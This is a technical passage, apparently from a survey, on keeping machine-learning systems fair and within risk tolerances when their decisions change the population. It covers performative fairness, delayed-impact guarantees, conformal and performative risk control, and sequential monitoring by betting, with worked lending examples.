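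Suppose loan officers respond to the model by raising the approval rate for women with negative predictions from 30% to 60%. More of these women then buy homes, so negative predictions are right only 39% of the time for women but still 55% for men. (Mishler and Dalmasso call the groups 0 and 1.) The model now fails the test it passed in training because the officers used its predictions to help women. The more a model changes decisions, the larger this effect can be.

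Demographic parity is unaffected because it depends only on the predictions. Equalised odds can fail in the same way as equal reliability. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining fairness by *counterfactual* outcomes, such as whether the person would own a home without the loan. Changing loan decisions doesn't alter these outcomes. But nobody observes them for people who got the loan, so estimating them requires assumptions about cause and effect. The approach also assumes that the population stays the same, which is false when credit scores fall or users leave.

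### Fairness penalties that disrupt retraining

An owner who retrains a model regularly might add a fairness penalty each time, but Jin and colleagues found that two standard fairness methods can prevent retraining from settling. One is the robust training that Hashimoto and colleagues proposed, which gives extra weight to whichever group has the higher loss. In an example with two groups that need the answers 1 and −1, the population shifts in response, the other group becomes the worse off, and the model swings between 0.2 and −0.2 forever.

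The other method penalises the variance of the groups' losses. This can destroy the convexity on which convergence depends, and it penalises a model for serving one group better than average as well as for serving another worse. Jin and colleagues instead penalise the squares of the losses:

average loss + κ × Σ (group's share × group's loss²)

A high loss now costs more than in proportion, but a low one is never a fault. Let φ measure how strongly the population reacts, β how quickly the slope of the loss can change, γ how strongly convex the loss is, and M its maximum. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

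φ × (1 + β(1 + 2κM)/γ) < 1

With β = γ, M = 1 and φ = 0.2, the condition holds for any κ below 1.5. For the condition to hold with a stronger penalty, the population must react less. In a special case with two groups whose sizes depend on their losses, Jin and colleagues also prove that raising κ never widens the gap at the stable point.

In simulations with synthetic and credit data, the penalties reduced both the gap in losses and the decline of the smaller group. They also helped a small neural network that classified handwritten digits, although the network violated the theorem's conditions and some runs were unstable. The method does not guarantee that the final gap is below a chosen tolerance, so the owner would still have to certify the result.

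### Fairness over many rounds

*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) gives a high-probability guarantee, but only on total excess unfairness over time. Its algorithm makes real decisions while it learns how the population responds. Over K episodes, the total grows no faster than √K, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the limit on the average per episode. Early episodes can still be very unfair. The proof also requires the population's response to follow a linear model, an assumption that Yin and colleagues say real systems often violate.

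Palit and colleagues compared two aims in a lending simulator. A lender trained for equal opportunity met that requirement early and then mostly pursued profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. A lender trained to equalise the groups' wealth served nearly everyone, closed the wealth gap and kept two-thirds of the maximum profit. However, borrowers who default in this simulator lose no wealth, so lending can't directly hurt anyone. This is why generous lending looks so much better here than in the model by Liu and colleagues, where lending can directly hurt borrowers.

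Valdrighi and colleagues study whether more fairness still means a higher loss for the lender after the population has responded. They consider only policies for which this tradeoff holds before deployment. On credit-score data, the policies that gave fairness a small weight did worse after deployment than a fairer policy on the lender's loss, on fairness, or on both. When fairness means protecting the worse-off group, this happens if approving a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leads to a lower later loss on that person than refusing them would. But if the lender measures its loss by accuracy, the improvement can come from applicants becoming less qualified and so easier to classify.

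### Putting the guarantee on the later outcome

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, apply the constraint to what happens to people afterwards. Their algorithm, ELF, doesn't need a formula linking decisions to outcomes. It needs records of past decisions, the probability with which the old model made each one, and a later measurement I, such as the applicant's savings rate two years on. To protect group B, the constraint function is

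g = required average − E[I for group B]

The required average could be the existing model's average. ELF, like RobinHood, uses importance weighting to estimate the average a new model would achieve. It multiplies each recorded I by the new model's probability of making that decision, divided by the old model's probability of making it.

Suppose the old model approved half of B at random. The people it approved went on to save 6% of their income and those it refused saved 4%, for an average of 5%. If a new model would approve 80%, the approved records get a weight of 1.6 and the refused ones 0.4. The estimated average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 6% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 4% = 5.6%, so g is about −0.6 percentage points. ELF then applies the usual Seldonian safety test.

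Weber and colleagues tested ELF on data about young people leaving foster care in the United States. The classifier predicted who would have a full-time job, and its delayed impact had to be no worse than the existing model's for either white or black people, with δ = 0.1 for each. In the main experiment, over 500 trials at each sample size:

- ELF never returned an unfair model. The other methods, which enforced ordinary fairness constraints or none, always failed the constraint for black people and often or always failed the one for white people.
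- With 1,000 records, ELF's models were 83% accurate, compared with over 90% for the others. The gap narrowed with more data.
- With fewer than 1,000 records, ELF returned nothing. With 4,096, it returned a model 91% of the time.

Weber and colleagues simulated the delayed impact in these trials, calculating it as 0.9 times the prediction (1 for a job, 0 for none) plus random noise. They also resampled the job labels. A model therefore met the constraint, in effect, if it predicted employment at least as often for each race as the old model did. Methods with other goals were not designed to do this, so their failures are weak evidence of how they would affect real lives. When the prediction had less influence on the outcome, ELF stayed safe but needed more data to return a model.

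Getting suitable records may be the hardest part in practice. A lender that measures savings after two years must rely on decisions at least two years old, and the guarantee holds only if conditions haven't changed since. Selective labels are less of an obstacle, because the lender can measure the savings of people it refused if it can still find them. But importance weighting can't evaluate decisions the old model never made. If the old model refused everyone below a certain score, ELF can't estimate the effect of approving them.

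ELF also assumes that a decision has the same effect on a person whichever model made it. This can hold even if a loan changes the borrower's finances, but it fails if applicants rewrite their applications once they learn what the new model rewards.

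## Can risk be controlled when the system's decisions change the data?

A lender can keep risk within its tolerance while applicants react to its decisions if it relaxes the system in small steps and knows a limit on how strongly people react. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this. Like other post-training calibration methods, it adjusts a single threshold on a finished model, but it collects new data after each adjustment.

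Two newer methods deal with a narrower problem, in which updating the system changes the decisions it makes and records, but people don't react. The owner then doesn't have to assume anything about how people behave, and can calculate exactly how a new version's decisions differ from an old one's.

### Relaxing a threshold step by step

Suppose again that the lender automatically refuses anyone whose score is at least λ, and that a wrongful refusal has loss 1. A lower λ means more automatic refusals. Applicants react by rewriting their applications, and the model scores some of the rewritten applications incorrectly.

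Let R(λ_old, λ_new) be the risk of using the threshold λ_new on the population that λ_old produced. The lender can estimate this risk for any λ_new by re-scoring the files it already has. But once it deploys λ_new, its risk is R(λ_new, λ_new), which includes the effect of the population's reaction to the new threshold.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start at a threshold that is certain to be safe, such as one with no automatic refusals.
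2. Collect n new labelled cases while the current threshold, λ_old, is in use.
3. Deploy the lowest λ_new for which observed loss + sampling margin + τ(λ_old − λ_new) ≤ α.
4. Repeat until a step is smaller than a set minimum, then keep the last threshold.

The term with τ is a guard against the population's reaction. To see why it works, let γ be the population's true sensitivity. If the lender moves its threshold by some distance, the reaction changes the risk at any given threshold by at most γ times that distance. Therefore

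R(λ_new, λ_new) ≤ R(λ_old, λ_new) + γ(λ_old − λ_new)

With high probability, R(λ_old, λ_new) is at most the observed loss plus the sampling margin. Step 3 keeps that sum at or below α − τ(λ_old − λ_new), so

R(λ_new, λ_new) ≤ α − (τ − γ)(λ_old − λ_new)

If τ is at least γ, the right-hand side is at most α. The lender divides δ by the largest possible number of rounds, so all the thresholds it deploys are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. It doesn't need to divide δ further within a round, because the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The proof also requires the loss to change continuously with the threshold.

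Suppose α = 5%, δ = 0.05, and the lender collects 10,000 files a round for at most 25 rounds. A normal approximation then gives a sampling margin of about 0.7 percentage points. The lender sets τ = 0.2, which assumes that if the threshold is lowered by 0.1, applicants' reactions add at most 2 percentage points to the risk. The current threshold is 0.90.

| λ_new | Observed loss | Sampling margin | Guard | Total |
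|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2.4% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.5% |
| 0.86 | 2.8% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4.3% |
| 0.84 | 3.1% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 5.0% |
| 0.82 | 3.5% | 0.7 | 1.6 | 5.8% |

The lender moves the threshold to 0.84. The next round's files already include the reaction to that threshold, so the guard resets to zero. If the observed loss at 0.84 is 3.4%, the total is 4.1%, and the lender has 0.9 points left for another step.

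The minimum step keeps the final threshold from being needlessly strict. If the lender wants a final risk no more than 3 percentage points below α, the minimum step is (0.03 − 2 × 0.007) / (2 × 0.2) = 0.04. Steps of at least 0.04 cross the range from 1 to 0 in at most 25 rounds, which is where the figure of 25 came from.

### A test with simulated applicants

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on public credit records. A model predicted each applicant's chance of serious delinquency, meaning a badly overdue debt. The system accepted low-risk applicants automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers. The loss was 1 when the system accepted someone who became delinquent.

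The experiment simulated the applicants' reaction by having them lower their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough for automatic acceptance, without making them any more likely to pay. The tolerance was α = 0.3, with δ = 0.1 and 2,000 cases a round. In 1,000 runs with τ = 1, almost none ended outside the target range of 21.8% to 30%.

This tolerance was very loose. About 43% of the applicants in the test were delinquent, so a system at the limit would accept roughly 69% of those delinquent applicants. The test shows that the steps work as intended, but not that they lead to a sensible lending policy. The guarantee was approximate because the test used a normal approximation for the sampling margin.

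Li and colleagues extended the method to the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. This requires a guard ten times as large, because a change that affects only those cases shifts their average loss ten times as much as it shifts the overall average.

### The sensitivity nobody knows

The proof depends on γ, which describes populations that don't exist yet. If γ in the lender's example were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the move to 0.84 could raise the risk to 6.2%, and the lender couldn't detect this from the files collected at 0.90.

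Li and colleagues suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the field. In their experiment, they could calculate that γ was at most 1.38 because they had written the rule for how applicants reacted. That limit was probably several times too high. Runs with τ = 0.5 still kept the final risk within α, and Li and colleagues think the true sensitivity may be between 0.2 and 0.5.

Past rounds give the lender some evidence about the sensitivity. At 0.84 it expected a loss of 3.1% and observed 3.4%, so the sensitivity over that step was only about 0.05, ignoring sampling error. Such a comparison can show that τ was too small, but not that it is large enough for the next step. For example, below some threshold applicants might find it worthwhile to pay someone to rewrite their applications. If many of them start doing so at the same threshold, the risk jumps however small the step is, and no finite γ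 exists.

A very large τ is safer but slower. With τ = 1, the lender couldn't even move from 0.90 to 0.88, and the process could take about 140 rounds instead of 25. The method also assumes that the population depends only on the current threshold. If applicants take six months to react and the lender collects its files after one month, the files will understate the reaction. The method doesn't cover changes from outside, such as a rise in interest rates.

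### Capping the departure from a safe version

Now suppose that applicants don't react and the same decision on the same kind of application always carries the same risk. The lender's data can still change, because each version of the system makes different decisions and later versions learn from the records of earlier ones. Researchers call this *feedback covariate shift*.

Conformal policy control, the method by Prinster and colleagues, starts with a version that is already within the tolerance and a new version of unknown risk. For every possible decision it computes the likelihood ratio, which is the new version's probability of making that decision divided by the safe version's. It then caps this ratio. The deployed system makes each decision with a probability proportional to

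min(new version's probability, cap × safe version's probability)

Suppose the safe version refers 90% of applications to staff, approves 8% and refuses 2%. The new version refers 30%, approves 50% and refuses 20%, so the ratios of new rates to old are 1/3, 6.25 and 10. In 1,000 records from the safe version, 8 of the 20 refusals are wrongful.

| Cap | Refer | Approve | Refuse | Estimated risk with adjustment |
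|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (safe version) | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 60% | 32% | 8% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| 10 (new version) | 30% | 50% | 20% | 8.9% |

The last column comes from importance weighting. At a cap of 3, the system refuses 10% of applications instead of 2%, so each recorded refusal counts five times. The 8 wrongful refusals then count as 40. As in conformal risk control, the method adds an imaginary case with the worst possible loss, which here gets the largest possible weight, 5. The result is 45/1,005, or 4.5%.

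The lender tests caps from safest to riskiest and chooses the last one before the first failure. With α = 5%, it chooses a cap of 3. A finer search would reach about 3.8, but one more wrongful refusal in the records would lower that result to about 3.1.

The lender can run the capped system with *rejection sampling*, which draws a decision from the new version, keeps it with a certain probability, and otherwise draws again. At a cap of 3, it keeps every referral, 48% of approvals and 30% of refusals, which produces the mix in the table. A lender with three possible decisions could calculate the mix directly. A language model has too many possible answers for that, but rejection sampling needs only the two versions' probabilities for the answer drawn. When the cap is low, drawing from the safe version instead rejects fewer draws.

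A Seldonian algorithm would reject the new version and return nothing. Conformal policy control can instead use part of the improvement, even if another company trained the new version. But the system can't try a decision that the safe version never makes, because that decision's probability is capped at zero.

### What the cap guarantees

The guarantee holds in expectation and includes an extra term for instability. For losses between 0 and 1 and a tolerance below 50%, the expected risk is at most

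α + (1 − α) × average relative change in the cap when one calibration record is replaced

If the cap changes by 1% on average, a tolerance of 5% becomes a limit of just under 6%. The proof assumes exact weights, but these require too much computation after several updates. In practice, Prinster and colleagues use an approximate method that treats all past versions as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples.

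They also adapted the safe-to-bold search to ordinary thresholds. Their *generalised conformal risk control* picks the least strict setting that passes along with all stricter ones. Unlike the original method, it allows losses that both rise and fall as the setting changes, but the expected loss can exceed α by up to K times the average change in the chosen setting when one case is replaced. K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the setting. In policy control, the owner knows the corresponding rate because they control how the cap changes the system's probabilities.

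### Medical answers, active learning and molecule design

The first experiment tested the generalised method on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which GPT-4o had split into separate claims. The system removed claims whose confidence scores fell below a threshold, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, this share stayed at or below the target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test or an older conformal method. This is evidence that the method works in practice, but the proof does not directly apply, because it requires a loss that changes smoothly and the share of false claims jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score.

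The other experiments tested the cap in *active learning*, where a model chooses which cases to have labelled next and tends to choose unusual ones. Prinster and colleagues used data on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use, and marked many of the unusual cases as forbidden. The cap kept violations at the 20% target while the model's prediction error fell. The error was sometimes lower than without the cap, probably because the model wasted fewer choices on forbidden cases.

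In the molecule design test, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and artificial scoring functions imitated the difficulty of designing biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of the proposals soon became infeasible. The cap kept the infeasible share near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control. Tolerances that high are reasonable only because a failed proposal in this test does no harm beyond wasting an evaluation, and a lender couldn't accept them.

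### A high-probability version

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guarantee in expectation with one that holds with high probability for each round's version of the system. In every round, the owner retrains the system, estimates the risk of each candidate setting on a fixed list, and deploys one that passes, or a safe fallback if none does.

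The risk estimate weights each record by the probability that it came last, given all the records but not their order. Suppose the old version handled one of two cases and the candidate handled the other. The old version would make the recorded decision with probability 0.2 in case 1 and 0.8 in case 2. The candidate would make it with probability 0.6 in case 1 and 0.4 in case 2.

- If case 1 came last, the probability of the records is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
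- If case 2 came last, it is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

Case 1 therefore gets 0.48/0.56, or 86%, of the weight. With a single old version, this method is the same as ordinary importance weighting with the weights scaled to add up to 1. With several versions, the two methods differ because the new weights depend on every version that could have produced each record.

Twenty cases can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so Guo and colleagues approximate the weights. They build a table with a row for each version and a column for each case, and fill each cell with the probability that the version would make the decision recorded for that case. They rescale the rows and columns in turn until each adds to 1, and take the weights from the candidate's row. On 70 and 80 medical records, the resulting risk estimates differed by about 0.2 percentage points from those computed with exact weights for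 the same versions.

The next step is to compute a single margin that covers all the candidates at once. This uses a *bootstrap*, which simulates random errors to estimate how far an estimate might be from the truth. Each of the 2,000 simulations multiplies every record's contribution to the error by a random number, then takes the largest resulting error among the candidates. The margin is the value that this largest error exceeds in only a share δ of the simulations. A candidate passes if its estimated risk plus the margin is at most α.

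Because the margin covers the whole list, the owner can choose any candidate that passes. The margin can also be much smaller than a Bonferroni correction, since similar candidates tend to have similar errors. Suppose each of 40 estimates has a standard error of 0.7 points, and δ = 0.1. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the margin is 0.9 points, compared with about 2.0 under Bonferroni.

### A guarantee for systems that settle down

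The high-probability guarantee bounds the chance of exceeding α by δ only in the limit, as the number of records grows. No theorem gives the failure probability after 50 or 500 records. The guarantee also applies to each round separately, so the chance of at least one failure grows over many rounds.

The proof's assumptions are also demanding for a system that keeps changing. The applications and the risks of each decision must stay stable, and every version must give every decision at least a minimum probability. The deployed versions must also, on average, approach a fixed reference version. The proof therefore covers a system whose updates gradually shrink, but not one whose owner replaces it with a very different model every few months.

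Guo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which the system's version changed. One system diagnosed breast cancer and could miss at most 4% of malignant cases, starting from only 50 records. Another picked one of six stocks and had to limit its chance of picking the worst. Both systems learned from their own records. The third was a language model that could decline to answer safety questions, and at most 10% of the answers it gave could be wrong. The high-probability method had the lowest risk on all three tasks and met its target as often as required, but it was less accurate in the cancer task and gave fewer correct answers in the language task.

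The language task used a fixed series of model versions, so it involved changing decisions but no feedback. The theorem did not cover this task, because a blocked answer has a probability of zero. The task still showed the danger of relying on old data. Learn then Test, which ignores the change of version, stayed within the limit when it started with 512 or 1,024 records from the first version. When it started with 4,096, it exceeded the limit in later rounds, because more of its evidence described a model no longer in use. The new method stayed within the limit in all three cases.

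When the system didn't change, the new method and Learn then Test both met their high-probability target over 1,000 random splits of the medical answers that Prinster and colleagues had used, but Learn then Test was much more conservative. Generalised conformal risk control kept more claims but didn't meet the high-probability target, as expected, because its guarantee holds only in expectation.

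### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Feedback covered | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative risk control | People react to the threshold | τ is at least γ; a stricter threshold never raises the loss | High probability, for all rounds together |
| Conformal policy control | The system changes its own decisions and records | A safe starting version; stable cases and outcomes; exact weights | In expectation, plus a term for instability |
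| The method of Guo and colleagues | The system changes its own decisions and records | A safe fallback; stable cases and outcomes; versions that settle down | High probability in each round, in the limit |

A lender whose applicants rewrite their applications needs the first method, because this behavior violates the stability assumption of the other two. A lender that retrains on its own decisions while applicants behave as before can use either of the other two and avoid guessing γ. None of the three covers a lender that faces both kinds of feedback and also replaces its whole model.

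### Which fairness measures fit

None of these papers tests a fairness requirement, but a ceiling on each group's error rate fits all three methods fairly easily. The lender can treat each group as a separate population with its own calibration cases. In performative risk control, each group also needs its own τ, because one group may react more strongly than another. The lender can then relax the threshold only as far as every group's ceiling allows. The usual shortage of cases in small groups gets worse because the lender needs a new sample from each group in every round.

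A gap between groups is harder to control because the proof of performative risk control requires a loss that shrinks steadily as the threshold gets stricter, and the gap doesn't. The lender would have to divide δ among the thresholds it might use. It would also have to add the two groups' guards together, because the groups may react in opposite directions. It might then get stuck at a strict threshold, since the guarantee that the final risk is close to α also requires a loss that falls steadily.

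Conformal policy control accepts losses that don't fall steadily, but its guarantee holds in expectation, which makes it poorly suited to limiting gaps in error rates between groups. Suppose group B's error rate is 8 points above group A's for half of all possible calibration samples and 8 points below it for the other half. The expected difference is zero, although every deployed system has an 8-point gap.

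The high-probability method avoids this cancellation because it could bound the difference in both directions for the deployed version. The lender would include both directions in the bootstrap, and the bound would still hold only asymptotically.

A simpler way to limit the gap in error rates between groups is to cap each group's rate. If every group's rate is at most 5%, no two groups can differ by more than 5 points. This doesn't work for demographic parity, because a lender can't keep every group's approval rate below 5% and still be useful.

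## How can a running system be checked continuously without false alarms piling up?

Every method for controlling feedback relies on assumptions that can prove wrong after deployment, such as a limit on how strongly applicants react. A lender therefore has to keep checking losses while the system runs. Ordinary statistical tests don't suit this job because their error rates hold only for a single look at a sample whose size the lender fixed in advance.

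### Why a daily test eventually gives a false alarm

Suppose the lender tests each day's reviewed files every evening for a violation rate above 5%, and the true rate is exactly 5%, which is acceptable. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 95% after 60 days.

Rerunning the test on all the files collected so far slows the buildup of false alarms but doesn't stop it. With a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced checks and 32% after fifty, and it approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

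Confidence intervals have the same weakness. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) simulated 36 monthly checks of a lending model, computing a new 95% confidence interval each month. Any one interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, but all 36 did so in only 14% to 18% of the simulated histories. If the intervals were independent, all 36 would do so about 16% of the time (0.95^36).

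### Betting against the system

*Testing by betting* replaces the daily test with one running measure of evidence. A sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and bets, before each case, that the system's risk is above α. After each loss z, the money changes by the rule

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ(z − α))

The bet size, λ, can be anything from 0 to 1/α, so the evidence never becomes negative. The sceptic can change λ at any time, but has to choose it before seeing the loss. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 1/δ.

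With α = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and λ = 2, a violation multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 2.9, and any other case multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20. Three violations in the first three cases would trigger it, and so would four in the first fifteen.

If the true violation rate is 5%, the expected factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the sceptic doesn't gain on average. If the rate is lower, the sceptic loses on average. *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, covers any process like this one. If the process starts at 1, never falls below zero, and never has an expected next value above its current value, then

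P(the process ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

A sceptic who stops as soon as the evidence reaches 20 ends with at most 1 on average, because no stopping rule can turn a fair or losing game into a winning one. If more than 5% of sceptics reached 20, the average would exceed 1.

The lender can check after every case, stop at any time, or continue for another year, because the 5% limit applies to the chance of ever raising a false alarm over the whole period. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid and the running evidence an *e-process*.

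The population can change in any way, and the lender can retrain the model, as long as the expected loss on the next case, given everything seen so far, never exceeds α. This condition can fail even when the overall violation rate is 5%. For example, if the system misreads one employer's payslips and the reviewer opens that employer's files one after another, the first violation makes the next more likely, and the sceptic can profit from the pattern. Reviewing files in random order largely prevents this.

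### How long an alarm takes

The time to an alarm depends on how fast the evidence grows. Because the factors multiply, the relevant quantity is the average of their logarithms. At a true rate of 15%, this is

0.15 × ln 2.9 + 0.85 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.070 per case

Reaching 20 then takes about ln 20 / 0.070, or 43 cases. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and a smaller bet.

| True violation rate | Cases to an alarm, λ = 0.6 | Cases to an alarm, λ = 2 |
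|---|---|---|
| 8% | 370 | evidence tends to shrink |
| 10% | 170 | 260 |
| 15% | 72 | 43 |
| 30% | 26 | 12 |

At 8%, the larger bet loses too much on ordinary cases to recover it on violations, so the alarm may never sound although the rate is too high. The lender doesn't know the true rate, so it has to learn a suitable λ as it goes. Timans and colleagues set it from the average m and variance s² of recent losses:

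λ = (m − α) / (s² + (m − α)²)

The bet size λ stays between 0 and half its maximum of 1/α. When the average is below α, λ is zero, so the sceptic doesn't bet.

That pause is useful because a good record can delay an alarm. Suppose the violation rate is 2% for the first 200 cases and then jumps to 15%. With λ fixed at 2, the evidence has typically shrunk to less than a millionth by the time of the jump, and the alarm takes about 280 more cases instead of 43. Timans and colleagues find that the worst-case delay after such a jump grows with the length of the good period and shrinks as the bet or the excess risk gets larger. Making δ stricter adds less delay. Lowering it from 5% to 1% raises the 43 cases to 66.

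Timans and colleagues tested this on a model that detects unfamiliar images. The share of unfamiliar images rose in steps. They set both the tolerance (α) and the failure probability (δ) to 10%, monitored many detection thresholds at once, and compared betting with a simple rule that sounds an alarm when the average loss exceeds α.

| Monitor | Average delay, all past losses | Thresholds with any false alarm | Average delay, last 50 losses | Thresholds with any false alarm |
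|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 408 steps | 14% | 77 steps | 79% |
| Betting | 563 steps | 0% | 349 steps | 0% |

The simple rule is faster because it does not account for chance. Using only recent losses speeds up both monitors, but the simple rule then raises false alarms at most thresholds. The betting monitor raised no false alarms in 50 trials, although δ would have allowed some, so it was more conservative than necessary. With the shorter window, batches of 50 images per step cut the betting monitor's delay to 131 steps but used far more labelled images.

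The lender can choose λ from a recent window of losses without weakening the guarantee. But if it also drops older losses from the evidence, the guarantee no longer follows from Ville's inequality, which covers only one start, because the lender is in effect repeatedly starting new bets.

The false-alarm guarantee holds over all time for each threshold separately, but not for a choice among thresholds. If a lender monitors 20 acceptable thresholds, each with δ = 5%, the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one could be much higher than 5%. The lender also can't assume a threshold is safe just because the monitor hasn't rejected it. Timans and colleagues say that picking from the thresholds not yet rejected would need a correction for multiple tests, which they don't provide.

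### Silence does not certify safety

If a monitor has raised no alarm, the system may be safe, or there may not be enough evidence yet. The 5% limit covers only false alarms, so it doesn't bound how often the monitor misses a bad system. With λ = 2, a system with a violation rate of 8% could run for years without an alarm.

To certify the system, the lender has to bet the other way, multiplying the evidence by 1 + λ(α − z) after each case. Once the evidence reaches 1/δ, the lender can conclude, at the chosen failure probability, that the risk is at most α. With λ = 0.6, a clean case multiplies the evidence by 1.03 and a violation multiplies it by 0.43. If the true violation rate is 2%, certification takes about 250 cases.

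At the largest possible bet, λ = 1/0.95, each clean case multiplies the evidence by 1.053 and one violation reduces it to zero. Reaching 20 then takes 59 clean cases in a row, the same number that the exact binomial bound requires. Unlike the binomial bound, a smaller bet doesn't require a lender to fix the number of cases in advance.

Timans and colleagues point out that this reversed bet supports guarantees about the future only if the population stays the same. If the population can shift without limit, past losses can reveal a problem but can't rule out a future one.

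### Confidence sequences and harmful shifts

The lender can use a *confidence sequence* to estimate how high the risk is, which an alarm doesn't show. It gives an interval after every case, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true risk. One way to build it is to run a separate bet against every possible value of the risk and keep the values for which the evidence against them has not reached 1/δ.

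A simpler construction divides δ among the looks, giving δ/(k(k + 1)) to look number k. However many looks there are, these shares never add up to more than δ. Combined with Hoeffding's inequality, the margin after n cases is

√( ln(k(k + 1)/δ) / (2n) )

With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 cases, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for a single look planned in advance. It is 6.2 points if the lender has looked after every 100 cases and 9.2 points if it has looked after every case. Methods that accumulate evidence across looks can give narrower intervals than dividing δ among the looks. In Xu's simulations of 240 monthly looks, the intervals from one such method were 27% to 34% narrower.

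In 2022, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas used confidence sequences to detect *harmful* shifts, meaning changes in the data that make a model noticeably worse. Many changes are harmless, and an alarm for each of them would lead to needless retraining. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, describe the test in three steps:

1. Before deployment, compute an upper confidence bound on the model's risk from calibration data.
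2. During deployment, compute a lower bound on the average risk so far, using a confidence sequence.
3. Sound the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than an allowed increase.

The chance of a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities. The test requires independent cases and losses with a known range, but no assumption about how the population changes.

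Suppose the lender found 30 violations in 1,000 calibration cases and allows an increase of 2 percentage points. If δ = 5% is split equally between the two bounds, the exact binomial upper bound on the calibration rate is 4.3%, so the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the live rate passes 6.3%. If the lender looks after every 1,000 live cases and uses the simple sequence above, the alarm sounds at the tenth look only if the observed rate is above 8.3%.

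This test checks the average risk since deployment, which can hide a recent problem. If the risk is 3% for 2,000 cases and then rises to 15%, the average reaches 5% only after 400 more cases, even if the risk is known exactly. The betting test instead looks for any time at which the current risk is above α. A lender might prefer the average if it wants to ignore brief lapses, but not if it must stop harm quickly.

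### Auditing the gap between two groups

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use the same idea to check whether a deployed model treats two groups equally. In each round, the auditor takes one applicant from each group and multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)

where an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. If the approval rates are equal, the expected factor is 1 and Ville's inequality applies. The auditor doesn't need to know in advance which group is worse off, because λ starts at zero and can become positive or negative as the results come in.

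Suppose the lender approves 60% of applicants from A and 40% from B. In 36% of rounds it approves only the applicant from A, and in 16% only the one from B. With λ = 0.4, the first kind of round multiplies the evidence by 1.4, the second multiplies it by 0.6, and the rest leave it unchanged. The evidence reaches 20 after about 76 rounds. Smaller gaps take much longer to detect, because the expected time to an alarm grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

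Few lenders have exactly equal rates, so Chugg and colleagues also give a version that allows a gap of up to a tolerance α. It splits the starting money between two bets, one for each direction, and subtracts α from the difference in each. The time to an alarm depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, a gap of 6 points takes about 25 times as long to detect as a gap of 10 points.

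For several groups, Chugg and colleagues suggest comparing each group only with the next one on a list, since if all neighbours are equal then all the groups are equal. An auditor who allows some difference between groups would have to compare every pair. For example, three groups with approval rates of 50%, 54% and 58% would pass a 5-point limit between neighbours, although the first and last differ by 8 points.

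The audit also works on a sample that doesn't match the population, provided the auditor knows how likely each person was to enter the sample. The auditor can then reweight the results, but this makes the bets smaller and the alarm slower. When one group's cases arrive more often, the auditor waits for a case from the other group, then bets using the average of the accumulated cases.

Chugg and colleagues tested the audit on credit, census and health insurance data. In the credit data, the model's average prediction for people with the same outcome differed by 3.4 percentage points between those with and without a university-level education. In the census data, the equivalent gap between people with and without eyesight problems was 9 points. To measure false alarms, the researchers made a fair version of each model by adding the gap to the predictions of the lower-scoring group.

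Experiments compared betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap could arise by chance. Repeating the permutation test on each new batch at an unchanged δ gave far too many false alarms. Halving δ for each new batch fixes this in a stable population, but after ten batches a limit of 5% has shrunk to 0.005%, and alarms come late. Betting kept false alarms within the chosen δ and almost always raised alarms fastest for a given rate of false alarms.

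Betting still kept its guarantee when Chugg and colleagues switched from a fair census model to an unfair one after 400 rounds. Even the corrected permutation test sometimes had a false alarm rate above 10%, the highest δ they tried, because the shifting data were no longer exchangeable. They didn't compare betting with other tests designed for continuous use, so the experiments are evidence against repeating ordinary tests but don't show that this version of betting is the best available.

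Their guarantee of an eventual alarm holds only if the gap lasts. If a gap appears for a month and then closes, the evidence may never reach the limit for an alarm.

### Fairness that changes with each decision

An audit of decisions can miss their later effects, such as a fall in a group's credit scores when borrowers default on their loans. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that estimates the current gap between two groups' average credit scores after every loan decision.

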